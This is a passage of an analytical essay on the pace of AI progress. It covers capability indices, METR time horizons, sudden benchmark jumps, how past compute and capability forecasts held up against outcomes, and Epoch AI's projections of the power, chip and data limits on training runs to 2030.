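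Several famous inventions produced no large jump. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's cotton gin was equivalent to 10 to 25 years of progress, and finds that penicillin caused no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis. There was also none in the capacity of long-distance communications between 1840 and 2015. An invention can be important without departing from the trend, so the fame of AlexNet or ChatGPT is not evidence of a jump.

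Whether an advance looks sudden can also depend on the measure or on the trend curve used for comparison. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of its time if ships were growing exponentially. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. It also lost money for years. People with enough ambition and funding can sometimes build something long before it is worthwhile, and to a small extent this is true of AlphaGo.

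Some of the jumps were threshold effects. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, no faster than the best ocean liners of 1909. Aeroplanes then improved gradually, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. The aeroplane that did so in 1919 was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record jumped.

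The missile of 1957 could have been predicted in the same way. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Anyone tracking rocket speeds could have seen that the record for the fastest ocean crossing would jump once rockets reached that speed, but past records alone would not have shown this.

Nuclear weapons arrived with less warning. Weight for weight, chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best of them. The bombs also depended on a threshold, the critical mass needed for a chain reaction. But physicists had only recently discovered fission, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth spending billions to build one.

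## Capability indices since 2022

Analysts now rate language models much as chess programs are rated against opponents of known strength, with test questions as the opponents. These ratings go back to about 2022 and are the most direct evidence on whether the models' abilities, and not only the inputs used to build them, have grown steadily.

### How an index puts models on one scale

No single benchmark can track models for long. Early models fail almost every question on a hard test, and later ones answer almost every question on an easy test. An index links many tests through the models that have taken several of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard formula from item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams:

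probability of a right answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 0.2, a model ten points above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one ten points below succeeds 12%. A fitting program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks, and the Elo formula for chess has the same shape.

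The formula does not fix the scale's zero or unit. For example, doubling every θ and b and halving every a leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025), so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. Between two of its analyses, Gemini 3 Pro went from two points ahead of GPT-5.2 to slightly behind it.

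The formula also determines what "linear progress" means. It can be rearranged as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If ability rises by r points a year, the odds on every question grow by a factor of e^(a·r) a year. A straight line on the index therefore means exponential growth in the odds and an S-shaped curve in the percentage of right answers. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no natural scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement. Nobody can show that going from 130 to 140 is as big a gain as going from 160 to 170. If Lewis is right, "linear" and "exponential" depend on the choice of scale as much as on the models. Stretching the scale in the right place could create or remove a bend in the trend, though it could not change which of two models released in the same month is better.

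### Eight curves and data they had not seen

Epoch AI published its main test for a speed-up in April 2026. The test used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time), an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

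The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line with one bend, at whatever date fitted the data best. The other five curved upwards, each more sharply than the last, ending with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted new data. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to an early cutoff, June 2024 for the ECI, and measured its errors on later models. Then they added one more observation and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to use errors over the following six months as their main measure. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that many releases close together would not look like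 faster progress, and checked whether dropping observations changed which curve predicted best.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up compared with a straight line from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three measures. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, and their line was also two to three times as steep. On any single measure, however, some upward-bending curves predicted about as well. The study is strong evidence of a speed-up, but it can't show whether progress has settled at a new constant rate or is still accelerating.

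WeirdML scores showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up.

The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. Epoch AI separated reasoning models from others in 2026, when it was already clear that the difference mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a line to reasoning models, because OpenAI had not yet released any.

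### The size of the jump

Epoch AI refitted its trend lines in September 2026, and they now rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

Some pairs of models isolate the effect of reasoning training better than the trend lines do. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one large Qwen3 model on the same day. The reasoning version scored 144.8 and the other scored 139.0. Reasoning training thus added about six or seven points, which is roughly a year of earlier progress.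 The jump came from a new method, but it was too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

The change in slope is less certain than the jump. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Almost a year later the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. Starting the line at GPT-4 therefore tends to make it look flatter. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend to data going back to December 2021. The slope went from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a speed-up of 1.85× with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 3.1×.

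That analysis put the bend at 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and even the late end of its interval fell in August. The date may be early because the two parts of the line had to meet, and when data contain a sudden step up, the best meeting point comes before the step. This is a simpler explanation than a cause other than reasoning models. Epoch AI's two newer lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, although the models they describe did not split into two groups until September.

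Since the step, the best scores have stayed close to their trend line. None of the 13 record-setting models up to June 2026 was more than 2.2 points from it, or about two months of progress. Extended to 12 November 2026, the line gave 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, at the top of that interval, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. From June to November the record rose by 11.5 points, which would have taken nearly ten months at the usual rate.

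### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses a similar curve, but the difficulty of each task comes from people instead of models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

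probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Ability here is log h, so when ability rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially. Epoch AI's "linear" trend and METR's "exponential" one therefore describe the same kind of growth.

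METR announced the trend in March 2025. An exponential fitted models since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Megan Kinniment, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that it was clearer than expected. Later estimates of the doubling time have been shorter, except when METR includes the early models:

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
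| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| METR, November 2026 | public models up to November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10× |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figure, horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. If it had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about nine hours by November 2026. The rise to 27 hours implies a doubling every 4.2 months, although the two measurements used different tasks.

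The individual measurements are much less precise than the trend suggests. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, which is more than a year of growth even at the fastest rate in the table. Lee also thinks that some of the recent speed-up may be a statistical artefact. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. As models solved more of those tasks, the results also came to depend more on METR's method of analysis. In March 2026 METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

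A model with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some two-hour jobs. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon's length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares models with people new to a project, who need longer than someone familiar with it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that success half the time is a low bar. METR answers that the trend at 80% success is very similar, though the horizons are shorter. These criticisms weaken claims about what models can do in a workplace more than claims about the growth rate, since a fixed bias in the human times would shift every horizon by the same proportion.

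### Percentages that shot up

Some percentage scores rose far more suddenly than either index. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which people judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The best score was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, at high effort, in results that Anthropic released in November 2026.

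Converting percentages to odds shows how much of such a surge could come from steady improvement. The odds of success on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose about 770-fold in 14 months. If they had grown at a constant rate, the score would have taken more than eight months to rise from 0.1% to 5%, which hardly anyone would have noticed, but only about nine months to rise from 10% to 90%. The best ECI score rose by about 21 points between the two dates, compared with about 17 on the trend line. General ability therefore grew somewhat faster than usual, but the index shows no jump comparable to the rise from 5% to 98%.

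Most of the FrontierMath surge thus looks like a threshold effect, in which the best models became good enough to solve a group of problems of similar difficulty. Unusually fast progress in mathematics probably contributed too. The published start and end points aren't enough to separate the two causes, and comparing them is less precise because the test was revised.

Anthropic's results include an intermediate score on the Remote Labor Index of about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the leading models in September 2026. The score rose by 18.5 percentage points in the first eleven months and by 20 in the next two, about six times as fast. Measured in log-odds, the later rise was only a little over twice as fast. Steady growth passing through the steep part of the logistic curve accounts for much of the apparent acceleration, but not all of it. The rest is consistent with the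 ECI, on which Claude Fable 5.2 was about six points above the trend.

The Remote Labor Index also uses all-or-nothing scoring, because a client can't use an incomplete floor plan or half an animation. This scoring alone can make gradual improvement look abrupt.

### A broken trend or a renewed one

The 2024 speed-up may be a break from steady progress, or it may be a new method taking over from an older one and continuing a longer trend. Amodei's view that reinforcement learning is the same scaling as before fits the second interpretation.

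The long records give that view some support. In January 2026 METR remeasured models from 2023 on with new tasks, kept the old estimates for earlier models, and got the same overall doubling time as before, 196 days. The ECI also looks steadier over a longer period. In Epoch AI's extended data, Google's GLaM had the best score in December 2021, about 109. The rise from there to 174 in November 2026 averages 13 points a year, close to the rate since reasoning models arrived. On this reading, GPT-4's year in the lead was an unusual lull.

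Both arguments depend on weak early data. GLaM was tested on few of the benchmarks used for later models, and the 90% interval for its score runs from 89 to 116. A straight line fits METR's combined series slightly less well than it fit the old series. The combined series' overall doubling time also averages a slow early period with a fast recent one, so it can stay the same while the current rate of progress doubles.

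*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers better evidence because it measures recent models without written reasoning. On 43 benchmarks, models that had to answer immediately could handle questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, performance without written reasoning seems to have improved slowly throughout, while models that reason in writing improved much faster. If so, the recent rate of progress depends on written reasoning.

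The steep rate may not last. Popst suggests that companies are expanding compute-heavy new methods from a very low starting level. If reinforcement learning once took 1% of a model's training compute, a developer can increase that amount tenfold twice before it matches the rest of training. After that, it can grow only as fast as total compute. Popst also points out that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers much help, so AI-assisted research is an unlikely cause of the 2024 change.

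Scores from late 2026 show no slowdown yet, and there are signs of a further speed-up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied the company's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the ECI. Their scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

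That estimate depends heavily on which models METR counts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models, and other choices of analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The results for public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, with no change in the rate of improvement. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had listed other possible causes of the spring jump. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have caught up, and it may have trained an unusually large model, which it could not do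 every few months.

### Where answers are easy to check

The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hardest on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a complex board game in which models struggled to learn from experience.

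Models have also improved at work that a computer cannot grade. People judge the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and those scores rose quickly too. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. METR had earlier found exponential trends in other fields, with very different time horizons.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how agents performed on real research work inside the company. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled roughly every five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points per date. Naam, in *The Most Important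 Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that benchmark charts exaggerate both the level and the growth of real ability, and finds that growth at 80% success was much slower than forecasters expected. At 50% success, growth is not much slower than on METR's tasks, but the October horizon is only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

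## Forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasting AI progress requires choosing a trend and guessing how long it will last. Extending the best-known trend in training compute to today gives a figure far above the actual one, while most forecasts of model capabilities have been too low.

### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and a retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he put its power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations a second. He expected machines that powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

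Chips reached the forecast speed on time. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) cites a measured 1.63 × 10^14 FLOP per second on Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The price was still too high, since Google charged $2.94 an hour for an A100, so $1,000 paid for two weeks' use. The comparison is also generous, because the chip reaches that speed only with low-precision numbers, and its advertised peak with ordinary 32-bit numbers was 1.95 × 10^13. The forecast is still good for one made more than twenty years ahead, and the decade isn't over.

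Moravec's forecast held up well even though the growth rate it assumed didn't last. In the late 1990s he saw computer performance doubling every 12 months. Lohn and Musser report that the compute a dollar could buy doubled only every three to five years in the decade before they wrote. Low-precision arithmetic, which suits neural networks, made up some of the difference.

Moravec also raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he put it at about 10^12 operations a second and thought an Apollo-scale effort could reach that in ten years. In the mid-1980s he raised the estimate to 10^13 and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 10^14, but the date hardly changed because the price of computing had started to fall faster.

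Moravec was less accurate about who would pay. He assumed that AI would have to wait for cheap machines, since nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. He did foresee that large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training and every customer would get a copy of the result. But Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, spread over 100 days, would take nearly 600,000 computers with the power he estimated for a human brain.

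### Four billion times AlphaGo Zero

On OpenAI's trend, the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017, 109 months before November 2026. That is time for 32 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 4.3 billion. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP by the estimates of the time, so the largest run would by now have used about 9 × 10^32. Grok 4, the largest in Epoch AI's list up to September 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. The extrapolation is too high by a factor of 1.7 million, or 6.2 orders of magnitude. Some later model has probably used more compute than Grok 4, but even if it used ten times as much, the extrapolation would still be more than five orders of magnitude too high.

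Epoch AI's newer figure for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, reduces the forecast error to under four orders of magnitude. But OpenAI would also have measured a slower doubling if it had used that figure.

In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI suggested only that the trend in training compute could last for "several more years", and warned that past trends can't show how long they will continue. It put the hardware behind the largest runs at a few million dollars and the world's yearly hardware budget at $1 trillion. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes fewer than 18 doublings, or about five years at the trend's pace. On these figures, without much cheaper chips, the trend had to end by about late 2022.

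Extrapolating the older trend would also have failed. A forecaster in 2017 who expected compute to return to doubling every two years would have predicted about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for late 2026, which is too low by a factor of at least 100. The two forecasts differ by eight orders of magnitude, and the actual figure is between them.

Lohn and Musser, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in January 2022 that the fast trend could not last. At cloud prices of about $450 per petaflop/s-day, a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. The cost would have reached about $13 billion by May 2023, as much as finding the Higgs boson, and exceeded annual US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, it would still have exceeded GDP by May 2027. By the end of 2025, training a single model would also have required every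 AI chip in every data centre for three years, and a supply ten times larger would have delayed this by only one year.

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend had to break, but it already had, as Lyzhov had shown the year before. They still described the doubling as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, although by their own figures GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days when the trend line was at 20,000.

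Lohn and Musser were right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but they were mostly wrong about what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specific applications than on ever larger training runs. Instead, training compute kept growing exponentially, though more slowly, and rose about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. The 3.4-month trend line reached a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021, and actual training runs had passed that level by February 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out at about 2.4 million. As OpenAI had predicted, compute kept growing much faster than Moore's law.

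Forecasters who were free to ignore OpenAI's trend line did better. In January 2021 the public forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, with several target dates. For one of those dates, the median forecast was about 17,000 petaflop/s-days and the result was 13,500. The trend line had already passed 20,000 in 2020, so these forecasters had evidently stopped believing it. They could revise their numbers as news came in, which makes this an easier test than a forecast fixed years ahead.

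### Too little faith in spending and algorithms

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford enough compute for AI that could transform the economy. She based the amount of compute needed partly on the human brain, and her median date was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares her assumptions with later estimates from Epoch AI. She was close on spending growth and the price of compute, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%. Over five years, these rates compound to gains of 3.7× and 243×.

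Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She slowed the rate because she reasoned that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than they would on general ability. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. The original rate would have given a gain of about 13× over five years, which is also too low, but by less. The true rate remains very uncertain, but nearly all the later estimates are well above hers.

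Other forecasters did worse on spending. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. About half were experts on various global risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of compute. Cotra's 2020 forecast was $1 billion by 2025. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates showed that the superforecasters' figure was too low. GPT-4.5 probably cost about $400 million, less than half of Cotra's figure but more than ten times the superforecasters'. Many participants had applied a modest multiplier to the current cost, though spending had been growing several-fold a year.

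### What people expected models to do

Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, reviewed forecasts he had commissioned in 2021 for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. At the time of the forecasts, models solved about 5% of the problems. According to *AI's bewildering rate of change*, forecasters expected models to solve 12.7% the following year, and the result was 50%. The odds of solving a problem rose 19-fold, compared with the forecast rise of just under threefold.

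The XPT forecasters knew about that surprise, or could have, and still expected too little. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
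| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. For instance, they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Their low forecasts for AI therefore don't reflect a general doubt about technology. But only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been settled. The four in the table are also far from independent, because models becoming unexpectedly good at mathematics would have surprised forecasters on at least two of them.

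Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate than earlier ones. Around the start of that year, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores for December. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and fairly close on two others. These forecasters had an advantage because the first reasoning models were already out.

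In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

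| What was forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 62% | 82% |
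| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | most of the LEAP panel | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

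Not all of Todd's forecasts were too low. His forecast of a six-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 looked on track in October, and his median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion, may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable in standing to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, because he thought models might solve hard problems with known answers long before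 they could produce new ideas.

A benchmark forecast is partly a forecast of what companies will work on. Many developers train their models specifically to do well on SWE-Bench Verified, and some AI Digest forecasters predicted high scores for that reason. SWE-Bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks where the median forecast was too high. On Cybench, some forecasters expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, since these would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks. Naam finds that models have fallen short of the time-horizon forecasts on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

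Revenue, like test scores, has exceeded expectations. The AI Digest survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, which explains part of the underestimate. But many of them also assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and it grew 4.8-fold.

### Extending the line or using judgement

Simple rules have forecast at least as well as people. In the XPT, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules, so this is only weak evidence about AI.

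There are hints of the same thing in the AI forecasts. Cotra made her estimate of algorithmic progress worse by adjusting a measured trend. Some forecasters who explained their Cybench predictions stressed how hard the tasks looked rather than extrapolating from earlier scores.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested an extrapolation of how well AI itself can forecast. In its *How well can large language models predict the future*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, so a straight line put them level with superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models had probably matched superforecasters. However, the institute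 last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has estimated their later performance statistically. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says that models have not matched superforecasters in its own client work, though its sample is small.

A forecaster who extends a trend still has to choose which one. In late 2024 the best score on FrontierMath was 2%, until OpenAI reported 24% for its reasoning model o3. A year later the best score was 41%. If the odds of a correct answer had kept growing at the rate implied by the rise from 2% to 41%, the score would have reached 91% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. The rise from 24% to 41% implies only 55%. A forecaster could not have told from the scores alone whether o3's result was a one-off jump or part of the trend.

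Todd had the same difficulty in early 2025. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts had improved by the end of 2025, after he corrected both habits.

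### Who was surprised

If progress was as predictable as the claim says, people who followed it closely should have been less surprised than everyone else, and to some extent they were. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted in six months generally took six to 18 months. In the XPT, too, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI outcomes, although the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 settled questions.

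Experience in AI did not guarantee accurate forecasts. The researchers who gave 2054 as their date were all published specialists, and Planned Obsolescence, a blog on the future of AI, concluded that the language models of 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. In another survey, from 2023, experts expected AI to manage simple Python programming in 2025, though Todd thinks it could probably do so already. Among the AI Digest forecasters, about a quarter had no professional or academic experience in AI, and most of the rest had five years or less. The groups answered different questions, so the comparison is loose, but following the benchmarks seems to have helped more than seniority. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest forecasters' median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by that December. Todd, one of the more bullish members of his panel, expected less than that a year later.

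People who always predict fast progress will also look well informed whenever progress is fast. The AI Digest respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to make bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, but were no more accurate. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years, overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, later revised this to 75%. The scenario was still among the more accurate forecasts, and it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

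The choice of forecasts can reverse the verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions and counts one success among the five settled by August 2026, the Olympiad gold medal. The four failures all came from people inside the field, and all were too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete.
- Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
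- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts from panels and surveys, while the ledger lists scores for headlines, so they could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same two years. Old forecasts are also graded selectively. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo grades an essay he wrote in 2021, before he was well known for forecasting. Few people go back to grade essays from that year by writers who never became known for it.

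The accuracy of forecasts depends as much on the period reviewed as on who made them. Todd's 18 months fall entirely within the faster trend that began in 2024, so anyone who had extended the older trend would have predicted too little progress. A similar review of compute forecasts in 2021 would have found predictions that were too high, because compute growth had already fallen below OpenAI's trend.

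## Projections of money, chips, power and data

Training compute can keep growing only if companies can find enough electricity, chips, data and money for larger runs. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, written in 2024, makes the most detailed case that they can. It concludes that a developer could probably train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which would be about as far beyond GPT-4 in compute as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

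### Four ceilings for 2030

The researchers estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow in 2030. The last column below compares those limits with about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, the size a run would reach in July 2030 if compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of the on-trend run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 0.006 to 0.2 |
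| Power across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 0.01 to 1.3 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 0.06 to 3 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 0.04 to 130 |
| Time to move data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2 to 60 |

The researchers assumed that training compute would grow 4× a year from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. At today's rate of 5× a year, the mid-2030 training run would need eight times the compute they judged feasible. That would exceed their central estimate of what chip supply would allow (9 × 10^29 FLOP) and come close to the top of their range for power. The study therefore supports rapid growth until 2030, but it does not clearly support growth of 5× a year.

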